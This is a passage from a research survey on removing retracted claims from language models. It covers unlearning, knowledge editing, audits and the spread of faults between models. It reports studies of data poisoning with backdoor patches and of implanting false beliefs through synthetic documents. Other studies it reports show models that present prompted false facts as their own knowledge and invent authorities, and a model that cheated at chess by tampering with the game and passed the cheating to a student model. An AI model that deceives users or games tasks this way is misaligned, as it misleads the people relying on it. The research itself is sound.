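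The newest methods are much harder to reverse. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that facts removed by its method did not return after further training on the retain set, even when tested with direct, indirect and reversed questions. With the *RepSelect* (2026) method, neither rounding the weights nor training on harmless text raised the probability of the forgotten answers by more than 0.1 points. Fine-tuning on data chosen to restore the knowledge was still the strongest attack on every method tested.

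Lee and colleagues test whether an unlearned model still contains the knowledge it was meant to lose. They run the original model on a question and replace its activity at one layer with the unlearned model's activity. If the original model can complete the answer, the unlearned model must still carry the information at that layer. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in a retrained model. When they compared models trained with and without certain facts, this score ranked 97% of pairs correctly, against 72% for a common measure of word overlap in the answers. However, the score requires a retrained model for comparison. Researchers can retrain a model with a billion weights, but a developer who could retrain M1 would use the retrained model instead of an unlearned one.

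### When only some of the bad records are known

All these methods assume that the developer has a complete list of what to remove. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied what happens when the list is incomplete. They damaged the training data of image classifiers in two ways. In the poisoning test, they added a small white patch to 500 of 50,000 pictures and gave all 500 the same wrong label, so the model learned to give that label to anything with the patch. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels of half the pictures in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each unlearning method a list of 10% to 100% of the damaged pictures.

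| Damage | Retraining without the known bad pictures | Selective synaptic dampening |
|---|---|---|
| White patch | No improvement when less than 80% were known | Worked with only 10% known |
| Swapped labels | Improved steadily as the known share rose | No improvement |

Retraining without the listed pictures removes their influence exactly, but in the poisoning test it left the model as vulnerable as before. Just over 100 poisoned pictures among 50,000 were enough to keep the patch working. Methods that imitate retraining with less computation failed in the same way.

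*Selective synaptic dampening* shrinks the weights that matter much more for the known bad pictures than for the rest. It worked on the patch because a few weights caused most of its effect. The label confusion was spread over many weights, so there was no small group to shrink. Even where the method worked, it lowered accuracy on other pictures by an average of 8.9 percentage points on one dataset and 3.3 on another.

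*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) tested a later method for poisoned data, called Potion, on a newer image model. With 2% of the pictures poisoned, Potion cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 2.3% and hardly affected accuracy. With 10% poisoned, accuracy on one dataset fell from 95.6% to 18.2%.

A false medical claim is probably more like the swapped labels than the patch. The documents that repeat it share no single visible feature, and they also contain sound information about the drug. These experiments used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. But they suggest that a developer who finds ten of fifty such documents should look for the other forty before choosing a method.

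### Checking that a removal happened

Suppose M1's developer announces that it has removed trial A's influence from the weights. An outsider can query M1, but the definitions of unlearning compare it with a model retrained without trial A, and that model may not exist. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) concludes that nobody can tell from the released model alone whether it meets such definitions.

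*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that even the weights and a full training log can't show whether a model was trained on a particular record, because different data can lead to the same weights. For example, if a model's only weight is the mean of its training data, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 28 give a weight of 10, but so do 8 and 12. The weight therefore can't show whether 28 was in the data.

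Something similar is possible in a neural network because each training step uses the average gradient of a batch of records. For steps that had used a particular record, Thudi and colleagues searched the rest of the data for a batch that would move the weights almost identically. The difference per step was about 10⁻⁶ when they used large batches on a small classifier of handwritten digits. A dishonest developer could put the substitute batches in the log and present the unchanged model as one trained without the record. An auditor has to tolerate small differences anyway, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

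*The Measure of Deception* (2025) replies that suitable substitutes are extremely rare unless someone engineers them. However, a developer who wants to avoid retraining has a reason to engineer one.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make checkable claims only about the procedure it used, and that outsiders must be able to inspect that procedure. One way to check it is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows cryptographically that a computation took place as described without revealing the data or the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) designs such proofs to resist two known ways of forging batches. The computation required is a serious obstacle for large models. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes proofs of full retraining as impractical and warns that some earlier schemes still let a developer exploit the random choice of batches. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End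 AI Pipelines* (2025) discusses another option, running the procedure on *trusted hardware* to protect its integrity.

An auditor can also test the unlearning algorithm itself. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), the auditor randomly chooses which batches go into the forget set, runs the training and unlearning, and tries to identify those batches from the finished model. Guessing better than chance over many runs puts a lower bound on ε. For example, if δ is zero, telling unlearned models from retrained ones 75% of the time shows that ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.1. Failing to beat chance proves much less, because a more skilful auditor might succeed. Because the test requires repeated training, it is far more practical for small models than for M1.

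## Removing a claim and what follows from it

Machine unlearning removes the influence of training records, but a reader who hears of a retraction usually wants to know about a statement. After the retraction of trial A, the developer of M1 might want to remove any of three things:

- the *record*, meaning what M1 learned from the report of trial A
- the *claim*, here Z, that the drug lowers mortality
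- the *conclusions* that M1 draws from Z, such as recommending the drug to a patient or assuming fewer deaths in a hospital budget

A model can lose one of these and keep the others. M1 may still state Z after losing the record, because it also learned from trials B and C or from news stories about A. It may also stop stating Z but still recommend the drug.

### Claims from 91 retracted papers

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested whether unlearning removes a claim or only the answers to particular questions about it. Their test, SciUnlearn, uses papers from Dolma, a public corpus used to train the OLMo models. One part covers 141 claims from 91 papers that journals later retracted, and two other parts cover computer science and medicine.

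GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote eight questions about each. Two were multiple-choice, two were true-or-false, two were fill-in-the-blank, and two asked whether a given reason explained a given assertion. The researchers kept the questions that OLMo-3-7B answered correctly or nearly so, and split them into two sets that asked about the same claims in different words. They then made the model unlearn one set and tested it on both. A model that had lost the claims should do badly on both sets. Other questions tested knowledge the model was supposed to keep, including claims from papers that the retracted papers had cited.

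The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers, before and after unlearning. NPO here includes ordinary training on a retain set.

| Model and method | Set unlearned | Score on that set | Score on the other set | Claims from cited papers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference | 1 | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 87.3 → 86.3 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
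| OLMo, gradient difference | 2 | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 | 87.3 → 68.3 | 58.8 → 56.0 |
| OLMo, NPO | 1 | 87.9 → 62.8 | 84.6 → 75.1 | 87.3 → 68.8 | 58.8 → 55.2 |
| OLMo, NPO | 2 | 84.6 → 83.1 | 87.9 → 85.6 | 87.3 → 87.2 | 58.8 → 58.4 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 1 | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 83.7 → 85.0 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 2 | 76.2 → 59.2 | 84.6 → 80.3 | 83.7 → 87.0 | 64.8 → 63.4 |
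| Llama, NPO | 1 | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 83.7 → 66.2 | 64.8 → 51.1 |
| Llama, NPO | 2 | 76.2 → 1.8 | 84.6 → 44.4 | 83.7 → 80.8 | 64.8 → 56.4 |

When OLMo unlearned set 1 by gradient difference, its score on those questions fell by 43 percentage points, but only by six on the other questions about the same claims. Unlearning set 2 seems to have carried over much better, lowering the score on set 1 by 33 points. However, a looser score based on shared words fell only from about 95 to 83 on set 1, and the loss on the correct answers rose by just 0.33, compared with 4.68 on the unlearned questions, so OLMo may have changed the form of its answers more than it lost the claims.

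NPO made Llama fail both sets, but also lowered its general knowledge score by 8 to 14 points. The score of 1.8% is also too low for a model that had merely forgotten the claims, since guessing would get about half of the true-or-false questions and a quarter of the multiple-choice ones right. Llama must have been avoiding the right answers or giving unusable ones.

In some of the paper's examples, unlearned models give the opposite answer. OLMo answered "False" to a true statement about the vibrations of a bridge after unlearning with each of the five methods tested. This is a poor result for a retracted claim, because a retraction isn't evidence that the claim is false.

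Paul and colleagues did not compare their results with a model retrained without the 91 papers. Some of the surviving answers may come from other sources that make the same claims, and a correctly unlearned model would keep those answers. They also tested only small models and did not test methods that target a claim's representation inside the model. But other sources can't explain why OLMo failed one set of questions and passed the other, so at least that part of the forgetting depended on wording.

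### Working out a fact from what remains

Even if a developer removes a claim in every wording, a model may be able to infer it from hints scattered across its training documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that a model trained on hints about an unnamed city could identify it as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in small models. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about invented chatbots and could then tell which of them had produced a set of sample replies. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

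A model can also use a fact that it no longer states. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer what nationality Tom Cruise has but can still name the continent his country is in. The paper tests six unlearning methods with direct questions and with six kinds of multi-step question, including some that require eliminating alternatives or reasoning backwards from a false consequence. One method cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on direct questions by 80% but didn't change it on backward questions. Gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B caused more forgetting on backward questions than on direct ones, so a developer can't rely on any single kind of question to expose a leak.

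Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried removing the supporting facts as well. In one of their examples from the Harry Potter novels, a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it from the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and that Arthur is Ginny's father. These two facts form a support set, and to block the inference a developer has to remove at least one fact from every such set. Deleting a row from a database view poses the same problem.

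The researchers searched each model for support sets of 100 target facts and compared three removals. The figures below are for gradient ascent on Gemma 4 31B. The maximum score in each column is 1.

| What they removed | Support sets broken | Neighbouring facts kept | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Only the targets | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| The targets and every supporting fact found | 1 | 0 | 0 |
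| The targets and a minimum cut of the supporting facts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Removing all the supporting facts made the model collapse. The minimum cut, which removes the facts the model is least confident about, avoided the collapse but left more ways to infer the targets. Full removal did much less damage to Qwen3.5-27B, which kept 71% of its answers about neighbouring facts. The method worked less well with more targets, as the average score for broken support sets fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. That score measures lost confidence in the supporting facts, so it doesn't directly show whether a model could still make the inference.

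This approach makes sense for a private or dangerous fact, where losing some harmless knowledge is acceptable, but it would be a mistake for a retraction. To stop M1 from inferring Z, the developer would have to remove B or C, and the program would choose between them based on M1's confidence, even though both trials are sound.

### Changing one stored fact

*Knowledge editing* replaces a fact instead of removing it. Methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit find the weights most involved in recalling the fact and adjust them so that the model gives a new answer. The difficulty is updating other facts that should change as a result. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, whose spouse is Mary. The edited model still outputs Rose as Alice's mother, although the new facts imply that her mother is Mary.

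The RippleEdits test checks for these *ripple effects*. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains several parts of the test using a hypothetical change to the name of the musician Prince's sibling. The scores below are from *SUIT* (2025), which made 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects with each of three methods.

| What the test checks | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
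| Logical consequences | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Indirect descriptions of the subject | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other names for the subject | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated facts stay the same | Prince's mother | 22% | 60% | 50% |

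The two newer methods worked perfectly when the question used another name for Prince but failed every time it described him indirectly. They also changed many facts unrelated to the edit.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both kinds of failure for five editing methods on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. On average, the methods changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and broke 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. They broke more of the latter when the model represented many of those facts in similar ways. The researchers' own method plans related changes together and rejects edits that seem likely to fail. It improved the scores by at least 7%, which still leaves much room for improvement.

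*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) also found that editing worked much better for the edited fact than for facts that follow from it. But some of the paper's rules are only usually true. One is that spouses share a citizenship, so a model that changes who a person's husband is without changing anyone's citizenship has not necessarily made a mistake.

The old fact may also survive the edit. *ThinkEval* (2025) proposes measuring how easily a model can still deduce it from related facts. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), the original facts remain encoded in the weights, and the edit only keeps the model from outputting them. Its method learned from a small set of edits which connections to switch off, and could then recover original facts that were not used in training.

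Editing suits corrections better than retractions. If a dose had been misprinted in the report of trial A, the developer could substitute the correct number. A retraction provides no replacement, and changing "the drug lowers mortality" to "the drug does not lower mortality" would add a claim that no trial has established.

### How firmly a model holds a claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model learns a false claim from many varied documents. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, one model writes news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the claim as true, and another model trains on them. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers implanted 24 claims, each in a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B, by training each copy on 40,000 synthetic documents and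 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The trained models applied the claims in tasks that didn't mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They also kept most of the claims after four rounds of argument with another model, and when an instruction stated that they had just learned something false. In a separate test with a reasoning model, longer thinking made almost no difference. Models gave up claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, much more easily. Edits made with AlphaEdit usually had no effect on related tasks. Claims that appeared only in the prompt did affect such tasks, but models often gave them up when challenged.

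Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as those trained on varied documents, but applied the claim much less in indirect tasks. Claim Z probably reached M1 in varied forms, through the trial reports, reviews, news stories and question Q, so M1 is likely to use it well beyond questions about mortality.

Direct questions can miss this wider use. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents, then had them play a card game in which the best choice depended on countries' capitals. The false training shifted the models' choices towards the wrong answer even for facts they got right when asked directly. Another test used misleading Facebook posts about arson in the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Some trained models no longer repeated the posts' inflated number of arrests but still said that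 people had been arrested for arson. Correcting the number would leave that impression in place, just as removing Z might leave the drug in M1's hospital budgets.

### Whether the claim should go

Paul and colleagues want obsolete scientific claims removed from models. One argument for this is that a model can't use a removed claim in a literature review or a new hypothesis, however the user words the request. The model also doesn't have to apply a warning each time the claim is relevant, which models do poorly. A warning isn't enough for private data or instructions for making a weapon, because the model would still contain the information.

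The alternative is a model that retains both the claim and the fact of its retraction, and stops drawing conclusions from the retracted work. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) argues for this kind of training. The training data deliberately includes false claims, explicitly labelled and paired with corrections, so that models learn to recognise and reject them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* makes a similar distinction for agents' stored records, between marking a claim as invalid, which records that it no longer holds, and evicting the record, which makes it unavailable. An agent should keep enough evidence to undo a premature deletion.

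Once a model has unlearned trial A, it can't warn a doctor who cites the trial, or recognise the error when the claim reappears in a search result or an uploaded file. Chatbots that repeated claims about bixonimania, an invented disease, probably had no earlier information about it that would have cast doubt on the fake preprints.

The table compares the goals on the drug example, assuming that each method works perfectly.

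| Event | M1 forgets each retracted trial | M1 forgets claim Z | M1 knows which trials journals have retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journal retracts A | It still states Z, correctly | It doesn't state Z, although B and C support it | It states Z and cites B and C |
| A journal also retracts C | It stops stating Z, correctly | It doesn't state Z, correctly | It explains that Z has lost its support |
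| A search result cites A for Z | It may accept A as new evidence | It may accept Z as news | It recognises the retracted trial |
| The journal reinstates A | It has to learn about A again | It has to learn Z again | It needs only A's new status |

Forgetting the claim gives the wrong answer whenever B and C matter, and after forgetting the trials, M1 could make the same error later. Knowing about the retractions gives the best result in every row, but it is the hardest for M1, which has to recall the retraction even when the question doesn't mention trial A and then work out whether the remaining trials are enough. It is still the better goal for published research, because readers will keep coming across the retracted papers, but relying on the weights alone to achieve it would be unwise.

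### Training on the correction or supplying it later

Labelling a retracted paper in M1's training data may not stop M1 from learning the paper's claims. Slocum and colleagues tested a similar approach by putting a notice at the top of every synthetic document, stating that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened the models' belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The models learned these claims even though, when asked, they easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy.

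Only one variant prevented this for every kind of claim. The researchers trained the model on conversations that included an instruction to *pretend* a false description was true, then tested it without the instruction. This would be an unusual way to present a scientific archive to a model.

Most retracted findings are plausible, so a "RETRACTED" label above an unchanged paper may have little effect. Paired corrections could work better because they explain what is wrong with the claim, whereas the synthetic documents still contained arguments for it below the notice. Gracia tested correction labels in the prompt but not in training data.

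A developer could instead implant the retraction as a fact, using thousands of varied documents that mention it. News that a journal has retracted a trial resembles the recent, plausible events that Slocum and colleagues found easy to implant. Writing 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, costs about $80, but doing this for each of the roughly 55,000 entries in the Retraction Watch database would cost about $4.4 million and produce 1.1 trillion tokens. Fewer documents might be enough for plausible facts, since the effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. It's also uncertain how well a model can learn so many updates at once. *ScienceMeter* (2025), which covers ten scientific fields, found that even models adapted to science had difficulty learning new claims while preserving earlier ones.

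Putting the correction in the prompt takes much less work. In Gracia's test, models that had given the uncorrected version of a law from memory chose the corrected one 91% of the time when the prompt showed both versions, labeled.

A model can also tell users that a claim came from its prompt, but training can remove this habit. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B false facts in its instructions. When the original model went along with one, it almost always said where the fact had come from. For use in safety tests, the researchers wanted a model that would treat such facts as its own knowledge, so they trained one on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model treated new facts from the prompt as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple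 questions, compared with 9% for the original model, and sometimes invented authorities to support them. The original model's habit of naming the source is far more useful for a retraction, because a doctor who learns that a warning came from a journal's notice can check it.

The disadvantage is that models can be argued out of prompted facts more easily. Even after the special training, Sutradhar and Roger's model gave up facts from the prompt under pressure more often than models trained on those facts individually. A doctor who insists that trial A was sound might therefore persuade M1 to disregard the notice. These experiments used false facts, which models often have good reason to abandon, so M1 may be less likely to abandon a genuine notice.

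For answers that cite papers, a live check is still better than training the model on corrections. Training is worth the expense mainly when an error is widespread and dangerous enough to matter in answers that don't cite sources, such as a draft hospital budget.

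## How errors pass from one model to the next

Correcting M1 doesn't correct M2, because M2's makers have already trained it on M1's answers. A fault can leave M1 by five routes:

| Route | What the new model takes from M1 | Record that would show the link |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | All its weights, which further training then adjusts | The name of the parent model |
| Merge | Its weights, combined with those of other models | The names of all the parents |
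| Distillation | Its answers, or its probabilities for each next token | The name of the teacher |
| Synthetic data | Texts it wrote, often mixed with others | A label on each text |
| Text from the web | Texts it wrote that somebody published | Usually none |

A fine-tuned copy starts with everything its parent learned. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to attack a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed on unrelated models. Merging two models needs no training, since software can average their weights. According to *Model Merging* (2026), merges make up roughly 30% of the models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. If only one parent had learned a retracted claim, the merge recipe doesn't show whether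 the new model will state it.

The other three routes usually pass on text, which a developer can read. M2's developers could search M1's answers for statements that the drug lowers mortality and remove those statements. But a model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it.

### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

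1. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal.
2. They had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They asked this student about its favourite animal, using 50 questions and 100 answers to each.

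In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original study, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why the shared starting point matters. Both weights start at 1. The model outputs a + b, and the strength of its preference for owls equals a. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 3, so its output rises from 2 to 4. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher did and is trained only to output 4. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each to 2. This doubles the student's preference for owls, although its only training data was the number 4. In a model whose preference for owls depended on a third weight instead,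 the same training would have left that preference unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues gave a more general version of this argument. If Δ is the change in the teacher's weights and g is the gradient of the output the student imitates, the student's first small step is proportional to (g·Δ)g. Its dot product with Δ is proportional to (g·Δ)², which is never negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to Δ, whatever the output is about.

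### Why reading the data doesn't help

None of the number lists in these experiments mentions an animal, so a filter that looks for animals has nothing to remove. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. These draws still produced 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Where the effect survived, part of the signal was in the number frequencies across the whole dataset, which a person checking one list at a time would not see.

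A teacher model can also pass a trait to its student through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases became 19.1 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the text was unrelated to dolphins and 18.1 points more likely when it contradicted that preference. The paper suggests developers may do better to record which model wrote the data and test that model directly.

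Other methods look for the signal in its effect on the weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the gradients of such data correlated with the change they had made to the teacher's internal activity, which might help auditors. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the student's weight changes to identify acquired traits, without access to the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that prevented the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. But *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that data attribution doesn't reliably filter out the effect.

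### How far the effect reaches

Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. For each pairing, the table shows how often the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any comparison model did, and the median increase in the animal's probability in those cases.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every comparison model | Median increase in those runs |
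|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but the effect is much weaker without it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. After training on numbers generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats, OLMo named cats in 1.7% of answers, compared with 1.5% before. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of combinations of training settings, so they had a better chance of detecting a weak effect.

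Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small add-on to its weights. The preference for wolves was strongest with a medium-sized add-on, and they found no transfer when they trained all the weights. The preference also depended on the prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when given that instruction and 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a small model when they trained all the weights, so transfer doesn't require an add-on.

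More complex traits can also pass between models with the same base. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts but never for prompts with men's names, so a test using only men's names would have missed the behavior.

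In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the finished text. A company that only collects another model's answers might therefore see less transfer.

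These experiments concern preferences, skills and habits, and a specific medical claim may pass between models differently. The most direct way for M2 to learn claim Z is still from answers that state it. But if M2 started from the same base as M1, removing those answers would not show that M2 is free of M1's other faults. For this purpose, "derived from M1" has to mean that M1 produced the training data, whatever the data are about.

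### How OpenAI traced its models' goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company traced an unwanted habit in its models to its cause. The models had begun using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

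The investigators first looked at where mentions of goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. Its instruction asked for playful language, which partly explained the difference.

The investigators then examined the *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rewards some of them, and training makes similar answers more likely. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

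This didn't explain the goblins in ordinary answers, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as training went on, mentions without the instruction rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The investigators also found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers show the habit, developers reuse some of those answers as training data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit.

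OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that suppresses mentions of goblins, but this did not change the weights.

The evidence for the cause is good but indirect. The account doesn't mention retraining a model without the reward, which would have tested whether the reward caused the habit. The search also shows how a filter can remove too much. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

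OpenAI also had advantages that M2's makers lack. It was tracing a conspicuous word that it could count, and it could inspect the rewards and training data and compare successive versions of its own models. A false claim about a drug is harder to find because it looks like any other sentence about medicine, and a company that had distilled one of the affected models would have had only that model's answers to examine.

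### Model family trees

Finding a model's descendants outside a single laboratory depends on what their makers disclose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One base model from IBM's Granite series had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct descendants had descendants of their own, so a fault in either could have reached far more models than a fault in any of the other sixteen.

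Many links are missing from such maps. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the models on the site name a parent, although some of the others were trained from scratch and have none. Makers don't have to fill in this field, and nobody checks it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that the files can contain a name that matches no public model, such as one that made sense only on the maker's computer.

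Information about training data is also incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that only 38,542 (39%) named any dataset. Even a model that names a dataset may have inherited others from its parent model.

Estimates conflict on how many models have a *model card*, the page that describes a model. Horwitz and colleagues estimate that over 60% have none, while Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67%. The second figure is probably more reliable because Laufer and colleagues downloaded and counted the cards. But they also found that cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates from parent model to child, so a warning on the parent's card may well be missing from the child's.

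Researchers can sometimes infer which model was fine-tuned from which when the record is missing. Ogawa and colleagues use the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and that models later fine-tuned from it, its children, inherit part of this increase. Suppose one model is unusually good at predicting a set of medical examples, and another is good at predicting both those and a set of legal examples. The second is probably the child, since it seems to have had the first model's training followed by more. Their program scores each possible parent-child pair this way and finds the family tree with the highest total score.

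The method identified the right parent 74% of the time when it had the original training examples, compared with about 17% for guessing in most of the trees. These trees had only seven to nine models. The method also needs every model in the tree and a list of all the fine-tuning tasks, and it doesn't cover merges. It couldn't yet find M1's unknown descendants among the 2.9 million models that Erfan and colleagues counted on Hugging Face.

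### Datasets that stayed in use

Similarly, a dataset can stay in use after it is withdrawn. In the years before 2021, the creators of several well-known image datasets took them down over concerns about privacy or offensive labels. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of pictures of people. Two of these datasets, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, had been withdrawn but remained available on file-sharing sites and inside other datasets. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), researchers used them hundreds of times in the months after their withdrawal.

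Derived datasets make it hard to stop errors from spreading. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* mentions at least 20 datasets that incorporate and extend Labeled Faces in the Wild. Someone who downloads one of these may never visit the original dataset's page.

Use of a withdrawn dataset can eventually decline. One count found 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four in December 2022, though the two searches may have differed.

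Journals have a standard form of retraction notice. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found no standard procedure for withdrawing datasets, and creators often withdrew them without giving a reason or telling people to stop using them. As a result, a researcher who finds a dead link can't tell whether the data are harmful or the server has failed.

### What the law requires downstream

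A journal's retraction of trial A doesn't by itself oblige anyone to change a model. Legal obligations are stronger when a company has used personal data unlawfully.

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can ask a company to erase data about them that it processed unlawfully. Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, applied these rules to AI models in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers three situations in which a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully:

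- *The model still contains personal data, and its developer uses it.* Regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. An order to delete the data would also prevent the developer from using them later.
- *The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it.* That company should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach. The developer may have to notify it of an erasure under Article 19.
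- *The developer has made the model anonymous.* If running the model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the original breach shouldn't affect it.

A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. The legal consequences for a derived model therefore depend mainly on what it still contains. A model can be anonymous even if much of its ability came from unlawfully used data.

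The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a broader test in its settlement with Everalbum, a company that had trained facial recognition on users' photographs. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that Everalbum had to destroy, within 90 days, any models "developed in whole or in part using" the improperly collected data. This wording covers every model with the data in its history, whether or not anyone could extract a photograph from it or measure the data's effect. The company confirmed the deletion in January 2022.

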